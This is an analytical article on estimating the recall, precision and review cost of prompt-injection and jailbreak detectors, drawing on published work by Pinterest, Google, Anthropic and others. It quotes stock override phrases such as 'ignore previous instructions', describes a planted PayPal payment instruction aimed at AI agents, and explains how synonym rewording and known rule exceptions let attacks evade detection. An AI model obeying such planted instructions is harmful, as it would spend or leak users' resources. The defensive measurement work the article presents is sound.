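Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for over a year to measure how often its users see content that breaks its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views multiplied by the sum of a risk score and a small constant. The constant ensures that low-scoring items can still be selected, and an item with no score yet can get the day's median score. When the risk model becomes outdated, the confidence intervals tend to widen, but the estimates stay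 right on average. Pinterest keeps the rates for sensitive policies secret, so outsiders can't judge how rare those violations are.

Marchant and Rubinstein tested a version that adjusts the chances of selection as reviewers' answers come in. They used seven public datasets, including one on credit card fraud. On a dataset of product listings, where about one pair in 1,000 matched, random sampling had a mean squared error at least ten times that of the weighted methods. Even in the most unbalanced dataset, about one pair in 3,400 matched, so matches were roughly 300 times as common as attacks in the invented example.

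Reviewers' mistakes matter more in this estimate than in ordinary review. Pinterest uses a language model to label the sampled items, which costs less than a tenth as much as human review. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating content and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content, about half of the violations it reports are false. With one attack per million documents, the same labeller would report about 1,000 false attacks for each real one. In the service's sample, it would wrongly flag about 2 of the 2,000 low-scoring documents, and each would add 5,000 to the estimate, so someone has to check every find a second time. Similarly, when Pinterest's figures rise unexpectedly, it sends the finds that affect them most to experts.

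### Comparing what two detectors catch

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace this method, capture-recapture, to a Danish study of migrating fish in 1896 and note that it suits any search for a finite number of things by two or more searchers. For two detectors the formula is

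total attacks ≈ (attacks found by the first × attacks found by the second) / attacks found by both

In the invented example, the rules find 4 attacks and the learned detector finds 8, including all 4 that the rules find. The formula gives an estimate of 4 × 8 / 4 = 8 attacks, but there are actually 10. It estimates the learned detector's recall as the share of the rules' finds that the detector also catches, which is 4 out of 4, or 100%, while the true recall is 80%. The rules' estimated recall is 50%, while their true recall is 40%.

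The estimate is too low because both detectors find the same easy attacks. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, the formula assumes that every item is equally likely to be caught. But both detectors easily catch an attack that says "ignore previous instructions", and both may miss an instruction hidden in an image. The learned detector catches 80% of all attacks. If it also caught 80% of the 4 attacks the rules find, the two would share 3.2 finds on average, and the formula would give the correct total of 4 × 8 / 3.2 = 10.

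With so few attacks, luck also affects the estimate. If two unrelated detectors found 4 and 8 of the 10 attacks, they would have all 4 in common about a third of the time, giving an estimate of 8. They would have 3 in common about half the time, giving 10.7, and otherwise 2, giving 16. Counting for longer reduces the effect of luck but not the bias. If the detectors kept finding the same easy attacks for a year, the estimate would be 96 when the true total was 120.

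Detectors that work in different ways can still miss the same attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an open-source project that added two detectors to a set of text patterns, one for sudden changes in writing style and one for word sequences that resemble known attacks. On the project's own test, the patterns missed 6 attacks, and each new detector caught all 6, because the attacks combined typical commands with capital letters. Results from Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest the same problem. If their language-model judge, their weakest probe and their weaker text classifier had missed attacks independently, the three together would have missed about 0.06% of them, but all the defences combined missed 0.2%.

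In *Fishing for phishes* (2007), Weaver and Collins used two lists of reported phishing sites to estimate the extent of phishing on the internet. Each list might favour certain kinds of site, which would give sites unequal chances of being listed, and phishers vary their web addresses to get past filters. Weaver and Collins therefore grouped similar attempts into scams and counted blocks of network addresses instead of single sites. In document review for lawsuits, *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) reports good results in simulations with a related estimator, though the method needed a new sampling strategy to be usable.

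Two text detectors usually find the same easy attacks, so a service should probably treat the estimated number of attacks as a minimum. Still, if the two detectors had only one find in common, the estimate would be 32, and the service would have good reason to look for a better detector. The comparison costs about $50,000, nearly all of it for reviewing the learned detector's hits. The service could do it for one month before deciding whether to keep that detector.

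### Planting attacks

Seeded tests are by far the cheapest of these methods. The service inserts 100 imitation attacks among the real documents and counts how many its reviewers confirm. Even if the detector flags all 100, reviewing them costs 500 dollars. The count reflects both the attacks that the detector misses and those that reviewers wrongly dismiss.

The strongest argument for seeded tests is that they can expose a process that doesn't work at all. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that their company runs to take orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, which were faults in the agent's behaviour rather than attacks. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the check's recall for such defects was about 3/23, or 13%.

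A language model judged each conversation, but the cause was that nobody had connected the check to its judgements. The model noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, while the check reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed conditions. A few planted conversations with obvious faults would have revealed the problem quickly.

Planted problems also let a defender compare tools on the same material. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) argues for comparing bug-finding programs this way. Collections of real bugs are rarely complete, so nobody knows how many bugs a tool should have found, but whoever inserts bugs knows where they are.

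The main objection is that the defender wrote the attacks. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) used more than 80 years of computing time to test eight fuzzers, which are programs that feed altered inputs to software until it crashes. In the 16 programs from a bug-finding competition, the fuzzers found 828 of 978 planted bugs (85%) but none of the 50 known real bugs. Bundt and colleagues think this is because planted bugs are close to the code that a program runs most often.

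Planted bugs were also easier for language models to find, though by a smaller margin. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), 12 models reviewed 42 hardware designs and missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). The real bugs were mistakes other language models had made when writing the code. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug usually changes one visible symbol, while a real one is part of code that a model wrote to look right.

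Neither of these studies involved an attacker. *Beyond Pattern Matching* did test attacks, and its text patterns show how much recall depends on who writes them. The patterns were the same in every row:

| Source of the test attacks | Attacks caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| deepset, mostly paraphrased attacks | 1 of 60 | 1.7% |
| AgentDojo | 17 of 35 | 49% |
| Garak | 3,294 of 5,968 | 55% |
| Open-Prompt-Injection | 128 of 200 | 64% |
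| The project's own test | 24 of 30 | 80% |
| InjecAgent | 1,796 of 2,108 | 85% |
| Entries in the LLMail-Inject contest | 978 of 1,000 | 98% |

A service that tested these patterns on only one of the sets could have concluded that they were nearly useless or nearly perfect.

With both new detectors added, the system caught all 30 attacks in the project's own test, but only 22 of 30 in a second set that imitated the tone of ordinary business documents. The difference is unlikely to be luck, because by the rule of three, 30 out of 30 implies a recall of at least 90% on the first kind of attack. The style detector alone caught none of the attacks in the second set. The project describes this as a fall from a perfect score to zero, which exaggerates the drop, because the perfect score came from the style detector and the patterns together.

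The project also tested what a determined attacker could do. The word-sequence detector caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none after someone reworded them using synonyms missing from its public word list.

The same problem can distort comparisons between detectors. If the invented service copied its seeded attacks from the list of phrases in its own rules, the rules would catch all of them and look better than the learned detector, even though the learned detector finds twice as many real attacks. Using someone else's benchmark may not fix this, because the same text patterns had a recall of 1.7% on one benchmark and 98% on another.

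A defender therefore learns more from a failed seeded test than from a passed one, because a detector that misses blunt, well-known attacks needs fixing whatever real attackers do, while one that catches them may still miss most real attacks. If the rules caught 80% of the seeded attacks, the service would assume that its 4 confirmed attacks were 80% of the total and that it had missed one, when it had actually missed 6. The estimate of missed attacks can also be too high, because some real attackers are careless. Simple patterns would have caught nearly all of the sampled contest entries, even though the entrants wanted to win.

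Attacks written by outsiders make better tests, and the best tests are real attacks discovered by other means, such as a customer's complaint. Checking whether each detector flagged such an attack takes almost no work. At the Illinois supercomputing centre, network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 known successful attacks, so the network monitor's recall on successful attacks was at most 64%, and lower if any others went unnoticed.

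## How tuning a family of rules changes the review load

Adding rules can catch attacks that the existing ones miss, but each new rule will also flag harmless documents. The total number of false hits is roughly the sum of each rule's false hits, because a harmless document that contains one suspicious phrase seldom contains another. (Articles about prompt injection are the main exception.) Rules overlap far more in the attacks they find, since an attacker who writes "ignore previous instructions" may well also write "reveal your system prompt". A tenth rule can therefore add as many reviews as the first while finding hardly any new attacks.

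Rules for network traffic also overlap in this way. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) sorts the rules that detected 42 security incidents into five categories and counts the incidents for each. The counts add up to 63, so some incidents set off rules in more than one category.

### What each rule adds

To decide whether a rule is worth keeping, a service should count only the attacks that no other rule finds and the hits that no other rule causes:

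value of a rule = attacks only it finds × loss averted − hits only it causes × cost of a review

Suppose one rule in the invented example matches the words "system prompt" and flags 150 of the family's 200 hits. Of these, 149 are harmless documents that no other rule flags, and one is an attack that another rule also flags. Removing the rule leaves 51 hits and all 4 attacks. Precision rises from 2% to 7.8%, and the monthly review cost falls from 1,000 dollars to 255.

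The rule costs 745 dollars that month and catches no additional attacks, because the service would have caught the rule's one attack anyway. Its precision is about 13 times the break-even level, so it would look well worth keeping if judged alone.

Asad and Gashi (2021) make a similar argument about layers of network defence. They say the important question is whether one set of defences would improve security more than another, not whether having several layers is a good idea.

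A rule's value depends on which other rules are running, so the service has to recalculate it after each removal. In the example, two rules flag the shared attack. If the service removed every rule that doesn't catch an attack that the others miss, all at the same time, it would remove both and miss the shared attack.

### Why one month is not enough

A month of data is enough to estimate how many reviews the rule causes, but not how many attacks only it would find. The rule covers its cost if it alone finds about one attack every 13 months. If it found one such attack a year, it would avert 10,000 dollars of losses for 8,940 dollars of reviews, so it would be just worth keeping. But it would still find no such attack in about 11 months out of 12, so a month without one doesn't show whether the rule is worth its cost.

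The service would need about 40 months without such an attack to be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the rule isn't worth its reviews. Attackers would probably have changed their wording by then, so the service has to judge how likely the phrase is to catch something the other rules would miss. It may also have options besides keeping the rule as it is or deleting it.

### Ways to reduce the load

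The table shows seven changes to the "system prompt" rule. The numbers of reviews are invented, and each change starts from the original rule.

| Change to the rule | Reviews for the whole family | Precision | What the rule can no longer catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 2% | |
| Narrow the pattern to "your system prompt" | 111 | 3.6% | Attacks that say "the system prompt" |
| Add an exception for one software company's manuals | 90 | 4.4% | Attacks planted in those manuals |
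| Require a second condition, such as "reveal" nearby | 71 | 5.6% | Attacks that use a different verb |
| Limit repeats to one hit per sender per day | 101 | 4.0% | An attack that follows a harmless hit from the same sender |
| Group identical documents and review one copy | 81 | 4.9% | Nothing, if the copies are exact |
| Log the hits without reviewing them | 51 | 7.8% | Everything, unless someone searches the log |
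| Remove the rule | 51 | 7.8% | Everything |

The family catches the same 4 attacks in every row because another rule also catches the attack that this rule found. Based on one month's figures, removing this rule therefore looks at least as good as any other change, and the last column is guesswork.

Teuwen and Zambon show how some of these changes work on real network rules. One rule flags any web request that contains the name of OpenVAS, a free program that scans computers for weaknesses. Companies use it to test their own systems and attackers use it too, so an alert is weak evidence of an attack. They changed the rule to look instead for a test string that OpenVAS sends when it checks for one particular weakness, and limited the rule to one alert per source per minute.

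Another rule flags every request for the administrator's page of ColdFusion, a program for running websites. Most of its false alerts involved servers that didn't run ColdFusion. The edited version records the request and raises an alert only if the server's reply code shows that it delivered the page. A defender who cares only about successful attacks loses little from this change, but one who wants to know who is attempting them will no longer see the failed attempts.

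A third rule looks for the default name that programs written in Go send when they connect to a website. Some malware uses this name, but so does Tailscale, an ordinary networking tool. The suggested exception skips requests with a header that only Tailscale normally sends. Teuwen and Zambon warn that attackers can use a known exception to avoid detection if it depends on something they control, and malware could easily send the same header.

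Logging hits without reviewing them is probably the best choice for the invented service's noisy rule. It saves as much reviewing as removing the rule would, and running a fixed rule takes very little computing. If a customer later reports an attack, the service can check whether only this rule flagged it. Over a few years, such cases could show whether the rule catches attacks that the others miss, which one month of data can't show.

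### What tuning saved at one security centre

Teuwen and Zambon studied a commercial security operations centre that monitors other organisations' networks. They had about 290,000 rule revisions and 390 days of data from two customers, a large educational institution and a medium-sized IT company. The rules raised about 30 million alerts, or roughly 700,000 for each of the 42 incidents.

The centre used about 9,000 of the rules only for background information. Only 791 of the rest, about 0.3%, ever raised an alert. Around 80% of those raised less than one alert a day, so a small minority of rules caused most of the review work.

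To find out what made rules noisy, one researcher inspected 54 of the worst and noted how each could be improved. The researcher stopped work on each type of attack after ten rules in a row yielded nothing new. Two experienced rule writers then checked the six resulting principles. The first four are meant to reduce false alerts, and the last two to keep rules from missing variants of an attack.

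The researchers next compared 182 rules in six groups, where each group targeted a similar kind of attack. They used regression to estimate how following each principle changed the number of needless alerts per rule per day:

| Principle | Estimated effect on needless alerts |
|---|---|
| Detect the malicious act itself instead of something that often accompanies it | From 0.51 to 0.10 a day in one group |
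| Raise an alert only if the attack succeeded | 36% fewer for Log4j, and fewer in two other groups |
| Limit repeated alerts | 99% fewer for Log4j |
| Add exceptions for harmless activity | No significant effect |
| Match a feature that variants of an attack share | 0.8 to 1.9 more a day in three groups |
| Match that feature wherever it appears | No significant effect |

Log4j is a widely used logging program with a serious security flaw. The 99% figure for Log4j comes from only nine rules, six of which already limited their alerts. The researchers calculate that limiting alerts on all nine would save 67 alerts a day, but only three rules still needed the change, so the remaining saving would be closer to 22.

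Only 8 of the 182 rules had exceptions, so the lack of a measured effect is also weak evidence that exceptions don't help. People may also add exceptions mostly to rules that were already noisy, which would make exceptions look less useful than they are. The model fitted well in only three of the six groups.

The increase from matching shared features matters more for a defender. A pattern that catches more variants of an attack also tends to catch more harmless traffic, so the service has to review more hits to gain the extra recall. The regression can't show whether the extra recall is worth the added reviews, because 42 incidents were too few to estimate how the principles affect the number of attacks found.

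Teuwen and Zambon tested recall separately. They asked an analyst to improve some of the noisiest rules, then ran the old and new versions on a public collection of recorded attacks from 2017. Alerts fell from 669 to 52, and the new rules still detected every kind of successful attack the old ones had. As intended, the new rules no longer flagged a failed attempt to guess passwords or scans that found nothing.

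The centre then ran both versions for 27 days on live traffic. The new rules raised 167,245 fewer alerts (98%), or about 6,200 fewer a day. This is strong evidence that a centre can edit very noisy rules instead of disabling them. The test doesn't show how tuning would affect a typical rule, because the researchers had picked rules that caused at least one false alert a day. It also provides little evidence about missed attacks. At the rate of 42 incidents in 390 days, one would expect about three incidents in the live test, and most rules would have had no part in detecting them.

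The researchers also suspect that recall needs no major improvement, because the centre said it had reported every incident within its monitoring scope. The centre based this on its dealings with customers, who may also have missed attacks.

### How security teams manage their rules

Few rules probably get careful tuning. *Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) studied about 130,000 rules that a security company used to monitor hundreds of networks, with records going back to 2008. The rules raised more than 62 million alerts, which led to 150,000 investigations. Only about 23% of the rules ever changed in what they detect, and most never raised an alert.

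About 650 rules, 0.5% of the total, produced more than 80% of both the alerts and the investigations. Only 16% of those investigations were false positives, so a team that disabled its noisiest rules could lose many of its real finds. Some overlap between the rules that produce the most alerts and those that produce the most investigations is expected, because every investigation starts with an alert.

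The company bought some rules and wrote others. NCC Group's *Ruling the Rules*, a summary of the study, identifies the company as Fox-IT and reports that its own rules had higher precision than the commercial ones. The company also changed its own rules more often, usually when staff had spare time or a rule caused too many alerts. It filtered the commercial rules without changing their text.

The company's rulesets shared almost no detection patterns. That is a reason to use several, but it doesn't show that they find different attacks, because two rules with no text in common can catch the same intruder at different steps.

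For *Alert Alchemy* (Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues, 2023), the same group later interviewed 17 people who write or manage rules at nine organisations. All 17 said they judge a rule by how many alerts it raises, and 16 mentioned false positives. Only three named missed attacks as a main concern. The interviewees had almost no system for learning from missed attacks, because they rarely heard about them.

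Too many alerts cause immediate trouble. At one company, a supplier added a rule that flagged every use of an outdated file-sharing protocol, which many customers still used legitimately. One employee said "it broke everything". Teams can't easily fix a rule they bought, because the supplier's next update overwrites their edits. They therefore tend to switch such rules off and miss any attacks the rules would have caught.

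One interviewee described testing new rules on traffic from several of the company's biggest customers. If a rule doesn't trigger there, the team assumes it is probably well written. The test protects reviewers from too many alerts, but a rule that can never match anything because of a spelling mistake would also pass.

### Fitting rules to false hits

When a service has no confirmed attacks, its only evidence about a rule is false hits. Any change that removes some of them looks like an improvement, and a rule that never flags anything looks best, because the data can't show whether a change would make the rule miss attacks.

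Small losses of recall can also add up before anyone notices. Suppose each of ten exceptions in the invented example hides 3% of the attacks that the rules would otherwise catch. With 4 attacks found a month, one exception would hide about one attack every eight months, too few for the service to notice. If the exceptions work independently, all ten together would hide about a quarter of the attacks.

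Some exceptions are far easier to exploit than others. One published rule that Teuwen and Zambon reproduce looks for suspicious program downloads, but skips several antivirus companies' websites and every address ending in appspot.com, where Google's customers can host their own applications. An attacker could become a Google customer and host a file there, but would have difficulty putting one on an antivirus company's site.

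Adding exceptions to a rule to remove past false hits may not reduce the review load for long. An exception for a newsletter that causes the same false hits every month will keep saving reviews. But exceptions for one-off documents will save none next month, and each will remain as a gap in the rule's coverage.

In *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, Long and Evans (2026) traced the histories of 6,859 public rules for searching computer logs. About 56% had at least one change to what they match, and half of those had at least two. Between a quarter and a third of rules alternated between catching more and reducing false positives, without settling.

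This could mean that writers fix one problem by bringing back another, or that attacks and software keep changing. We can't tell which from the histories, because they don't record the hits or attacks that followed each edit. Long and Evans also used a language model to infer the purpose of each change, although people checked its judgements.

### Safeguards

Before using an edited rule, a service can run the old and new versions on stored documents and list the hits that would disappear. Someone can then check these hits for attacks that earlier reviewers wrongly dismissed. Rescanning a month's documents would cost only about 28 dollars at the invented prices used earlier.

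The service should write the edit using one month's hits and count the reviews it saves on another month's. Otherwise, the service can't tell whether the edit removes a lasting source of false hits or just fits the first month's documents.

It also helps to keep a fixed set of test attacks and reject any edit that makes the family miss one it used to catch. The set should include every confirmed attack, along with seeded tests. In the invented example, the rules would find 48 attacks in a year. An edit that loses none of them probably hides no more than about 6% of such attacks, by the rule of three. But the old rules could find all of these attacks, so the set also needs attacks that were discovered in other ways. It helps to hide some tests from the rule writers too, because they may otherwise fit the rules to the tests.

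The service could keep logging the hits that an exception removes and review a few each month. If an exception removes 110 hits, reviewing 11 of them costs 55 dollars and gives a one-in-ten chance of catching an attack among the 110. That isn't much protection, but the review may show that the exception covers more than its writer intended.

Each exception should come with a written reason and a date for checking whether it is still needed. Vermeer and colleagues interviewed 17 people, and the most common request, made by 6 of them, was for better documentation of rules, including the history of changes. Without such a record, the next person to edit a rule can't tell whether an odd condition blocks an old false hit or catches an old attack.

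### Rules written by language models

Language models can now write detection rules for a few dollars each. In *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025) tested a system that their company, Sublime Security, built to write rules that detect malicious email. The system drafts a rule from one malicious email, runs the rule on past mail and revises it. A person then has to approve the result.

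The researchers hid one human-written rule at a time from the system, then gave it an email that the hidden rule would have caught. They ran both rules on about 45,000 emails that people had submitted to the company for analysis. They selected 18 human-written rules and published results for 11, which add up as follows:

| Total for 11 rules | Written by people | Written by the system |
|---|---|---|
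| Hits | 3,411 | 756 |
| Malicious emails found | 3,345 | 740 |
| Malicious emails that no other rule found | 2,428 | 588 |
| Harmless emails flagged | 66 | 16 |

Precision is about 98% in both columns, but the system's rules found less than a quarter as many malicious emails as the people's rules. Bertiger and colleagues expected the system's rules to be narrower because it worked from one email, while people drew on a much larger collection. Precision would probably be far lower on ordinary mail, where malicious messages are rarer.

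The researchers score each rule by averaging its precision and the share of its hits that are malicious emails no other rule found. Including unique finds is sensible, but both figures are proportions, so the score doesn't reflect how many attacks a rule finds. For fake voicemail messages, the system's rule had 6 hits and 5 unique finds, while the human rule had 344 hits and 264 unique finds. The system's rule scored higher, 0.917 against 0.826, but switching to it would save 338 reviews and lose 259 unique finds.

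Writing each of the system's rules cost between 1.51 and 5.13 dollars in model use. At the invented price of 5 dollars per review, a single false hit costs about as much as writing the most expensive rule. Low writing costs make it easier to build a large family of rules, but the service still has to check what each new rule adds.

### Noisy rules and automatic triage

In *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a service could leave its rules noisy and let a machine-learning system sort the hits. They used DeepCASE, which groups network alerts by the earlier alerts on the same machine. People label each group, and DeepCASE gives new alerts the label of a similar group. A person reviews the alerts it can't place.

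The researchers used five weeks of alerts from an educational institution. No real incidents occurred in that time, so they added recordings of ten successful attacks, which produced 616 alerts. They then removed the alerts of noisy rules to imitate three levels of tuning. The results below are averages over five runs, and the third column counts both the alerts that DeepCASE couldn't place and those it classed as attacks:

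| Tuning | Alerts tested | Alerts left for people | Share of those that came from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 million | about 104,900 | 0.6% |
| Light | 3.4 million | about 193,500 | 0.3% |
| Medium | 218,000 | about 24,500 | 2.5% |
| Heavy | 79,000 | about 12,300 | 5.0% |

Heavy tuning removed 99.6% of the irrelevant alerts before DeepCASE processed them. The share of attack alerts that DeepCASE classified correctly rose from 0.3% to 71.7%. Without the tuning, DeepCASE passed nearly all the other attack alerts to people as ones it couldn't classify, so it missed few of them. Heavy tuning therefore helped mainly by cutting the number of alerts people had to review by almost nine tenths.

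These figures probably overstate DeepCASE's performance, because the researchers copied some attack alerts from the test data into its training data. They did this at every level of tuning, so the comparison between levels is more reliable than the figures. The tuning removed none of the attack alerts, but there were only ten attacks, so this is weak evidence that such heavy filtering is safe.

Light tuning removed more than 80% of all alerts but nearly doubled the number people had to review, because DeepCASE could classify fewer of those that remained. A service that tunes its rules before passing alerts to an automatic classifier therefore needs to count the remaining reviews as well as the alerts that tuning removes.

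## Putting a cheap filter in front of a costly judge

A cascade is a chain of detectors in which each stage examines only what the previous stage flagged. The first stage is usually a fast filter that can scan everything. Next comes a slower, more accurate judge, often a large language model, and people review what the judge keeps. Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues built a cascade by running DeepCASE on alerts that rules had already raised.

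### What a cascade finds and what it costs

An attack reaches a reviewer only if every stage flags it, so the recalls multiply:

recall of the cascade = filter's recall × judge's recall on the attacks that reach it

The false-positive rates multiply in the same way. Precision and cost follow:

final precision = attacks that both stages flag / all items that both stages flag

cost = items × cost of filtering one + filter's hits × cost of judging one + judge's hits × cost of a review

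Suppose the service in the invented example loosens its rules until they produce 2,000 hits a month, including 6 of the 10 attacks. A language model checks each hit for 1 cent and passes on 95% of the attacks and 5% of the harmless documents to human reviewers. On average, they review about 105 hits a month, of which 5.7 are attacks. The reviews cost 527 dollars and the model costs 20 dollars, for a total of about 550 dollars.

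| Invented example, one month | Reviews | Attacks confirmed | Cost in dollars | Cost per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 200 | 4 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Broad rules | 2,000 | 6 | 10,000 | 1,667 |
| Broad rules, then the model | 105 | 5.7 | 550 | 96 |
| Learned detector | 10,008 | 8 | 50,040 | 6,255 |
| Learned detector, then the model | 508 | 7.6 | 2,640 | 347 |
| The model on every document | 500,010 | 9.5 | 2.6 million | 274,000 |

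These costs exclude running the rules or the learned detector, and are based on the assumption that reviewers recognise every attack. Starting with the learned detector instead of the broad rules finds 1.9 more attacks for about 2,090 dollars, or 1,100 dollars each. If running the detector costs a hundredth of a cent per document, each extra attack found costs about 1,630 dollars. At one cent per document, each would cost about 54,000 dollars.

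The last row of the table shows that the model is weak by itself. It is only 19 times more likely to keep an attack than a harmless document, while the broad rules are about 3,000 times more likely to flag an attack than a harmless document. In a cascade, the two ratios multiply to about 57,000, so adding the model to the rules raises precision from 0.3% to 5.4%. Running the model first would find the same attacks, but the model would have to process all 10 million documents, which would cost $100,000.

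A filter can also be much broader when a model screens its hits before people review them. The model cuts the average cost of a harmless hit from 5 dollars, the cost of a review, to 26 cents, which covers 1 cent for the model and a 5% chance of a review. If confirming an attack averts a loss of 10,000 dollars, the filter breaks even when about one in 37,000 of its hits is an attack, compared with one in 2,000 without the model.

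### Series or side by side

A service can also run two detectors side by side and review anything that either flags. An attack then escapes only if both miss it. If they miss attacks independently,

recall side by side = 1 − (1 − first recall) × (1 − second recall)

Together, the broad rules and the learned detector would flag 92% of attacks, or 9.2 a month. Their false hits roughly sum, so people would have to review about 12,000 documents, at a cost of $60,000.

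If the same two detectors ran in series, they would find 4.8 attacks. The formula predicts that both would flag only 2 harmless documents a month, so 7 reviews would cost 35 dollars. That figure is too low to trust, because the formula treats the two detectors' false alarms as unrelated, and a document full of suspicious phrases is likely to set off both.

The service could also run both detectors side by side as the filter and send all 12,000 hits to the language model. On the same assumptions, people would confirm 8.7 attacks for about 3,160 dollars.

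### Why a filter's hits are harder to judge

The formula for a cascade's recall is exact if the defender measures the judge on the documents that the filter passes to it. The invented example instead assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the filter's, so the judge keeps 5% of harmless documents whether or not they matched a rule.

That is probably too optimistic, because the filter has already removed the easy documents, such as ordinary invoices. The documents that reach the model all contain a phrase that somebody associated with attacks. Some are harmless, such as a security newsletter quoting "ignore previous instructions". On public harmless prompts of this kind, the best detector trained for *PIDS-Bench* had a false-positive rate of 31%. If the model did no better on the broad rules' harmless hits, people would review about 624 documents, the total cost would be 3,140 dollars,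 and precision would be 0.9%.

Shared errors have the opposite effect on attacks. If both stages tend to miss the same attacks, a cascade loses fewer than the formula predicts. An attack that matches a known phrase is likely to be blunt, so the model may keep more than 95% of those it receives. Running the detectors side by side helps less when their misses overlap this way, because the second catches few attacks that the first misses.

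### Google's scan of the web

Google used a cascade to search Common Crawl, in work it reported in April 2026. Each monthly snapshot of the archive contains 2 to 3 billion pages. Google first searched for popular phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Its language model, Gemini, then classified the intent of each suspicious passage and judged whether the passage fit the page's narrative. Finally, people checked the results.

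Most of the raw matches were educational text, because pages that explain an attack usually quote it, and people write most about the best-known phrases. A model that reads the rest of the page can tell a quotation from a planted instruction, since the same sentence fits an article about prompt injection but looks odd in a recipe.

Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more in the malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish how many pages matched the phrases, how many of those Gemini kept, or how many of those human reviewers confirmed, so outsiders cannot calculate the precision of any stage. Even with those counts, they could not tell how many real injections Gemini dropped.

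The missing counts also make the 32% hard to interpret. The increase could easily be luck if it was from 25 pages to 33, but not if it was from 2,500 to 3,300. Snapshots differ in size as well, and Google doesn't say whether it corrected for that.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a similar hunt that the security company Forcepoint published the same week. Forcepoint also started from phrases. One page it found contained complete PayPal payment instructions aimed at AI agents that can spend money.

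### Starting with a learned detector

A learned detector can serve as the filter if it needs almost no compute per item. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a cascade at the AI company Anthropic. The cascade is designed to detect jailbreaks, or attempts to trick a language model into giving harmful answers, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

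The filter is a probe attached to the company's Claude model. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from a small language model also scores the exchange. The system then refuses or allows the exchange based on a weighted average of the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, which is roughly its false-positive rate.

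Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, using their own version of the previous system as the baseline for compute:

| Design | Relative compute | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
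| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The third design shows why the filter has to use very little compute. Its first stage used about a third as much compute per item as its second and escalated about 10% of traffic. By the cost formula, the first stage accounted for 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.10), or 77%, of the total. Replacing it with a probe that uses almost no compute cut the total by a further factor of eight. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the remaining overhead at about 1% additional compute.

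The probe saved compute, but false refusals rose slightly, from 0.036% to 0.050%. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original classifiers, but most of that drop had already appeared in their own version of the older system.

The evidence on recall comes from people hired to break the system, who found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours. At the third design's rate of five in 569,000 attempts, we would expect them to find about 1.7. The difference is too small to show that the newer cascade is better.

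No person reviews these hits, because the system refuses to answer. At the same 0.05% rate, the invented service would need 5,000 reviews a month, which would cost $25,000.

An attack that the probe misses never reaches the classifier. *Exstill* (2026), a proposal for a specialised chip, describes this as the tradeoff for the compute that cascades save. To reduce such misses in their third design, Cunningham and colleagues set the filter's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

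A filter can also settle the clear cases in both directions. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built a cascade that looks for requests for help with cyberattacks. A request with a low probe score passes, one with a high score counts as a hit straight away, and only those in between go to a language model. The recall formula then has two parts:

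recall = share of attacks above the upper threshold + share between the thresholds × judge's recall on those

This prevents the model from dropping the attacks that the filter detects with the highest confidence. The cascade sent less than 10% of requests to the model. It made fewer errors than the model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Harmless requests that are hard to classify remain a problem, because attackers' requests look much like common requests from people who defend computer systems.

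### Counting referrals

Many layered defences allow an item, block it or refer it to a person. Their makers have to decide whether a referral counts as a detection before they can report recall and a false-positive rate.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, show how much depends on that decision. The paper was first posted in April 2026, and the figures here come from a later, corrected version. They audited their own system, which protects AI assistants that call outside tools. It combines text rules with a comparison to known attacks, and can also use a small language model, Llama 3. The test had 5,000 texts, of which 3,479 were attacks.

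Without the language model, the system allowed 1,525 texts, blocked 51 and referred the other 3,424 (68.5%) to a person. With the model, the system blocked 1,492 of those referred texts, which cut referrals to 38.6% of all texts.

| What counts as a detection | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks and referrals, with or without the model | 94.8% | 11.7% | 94.9% |
| Blocks only, without the model | 0.8% | 1.5% | 54.9% |
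| Blocks only, with the model | 42.3% | 4.7% | 95.3% |

The first row alone doesn't show that people had to judge most of the system's traffic, so a reader who saw only that row would take the system for an accurate detector. Combining the 94.8% recall with the 1.5% false-positive rate would be even more misleading, because no version of the system achieved both.

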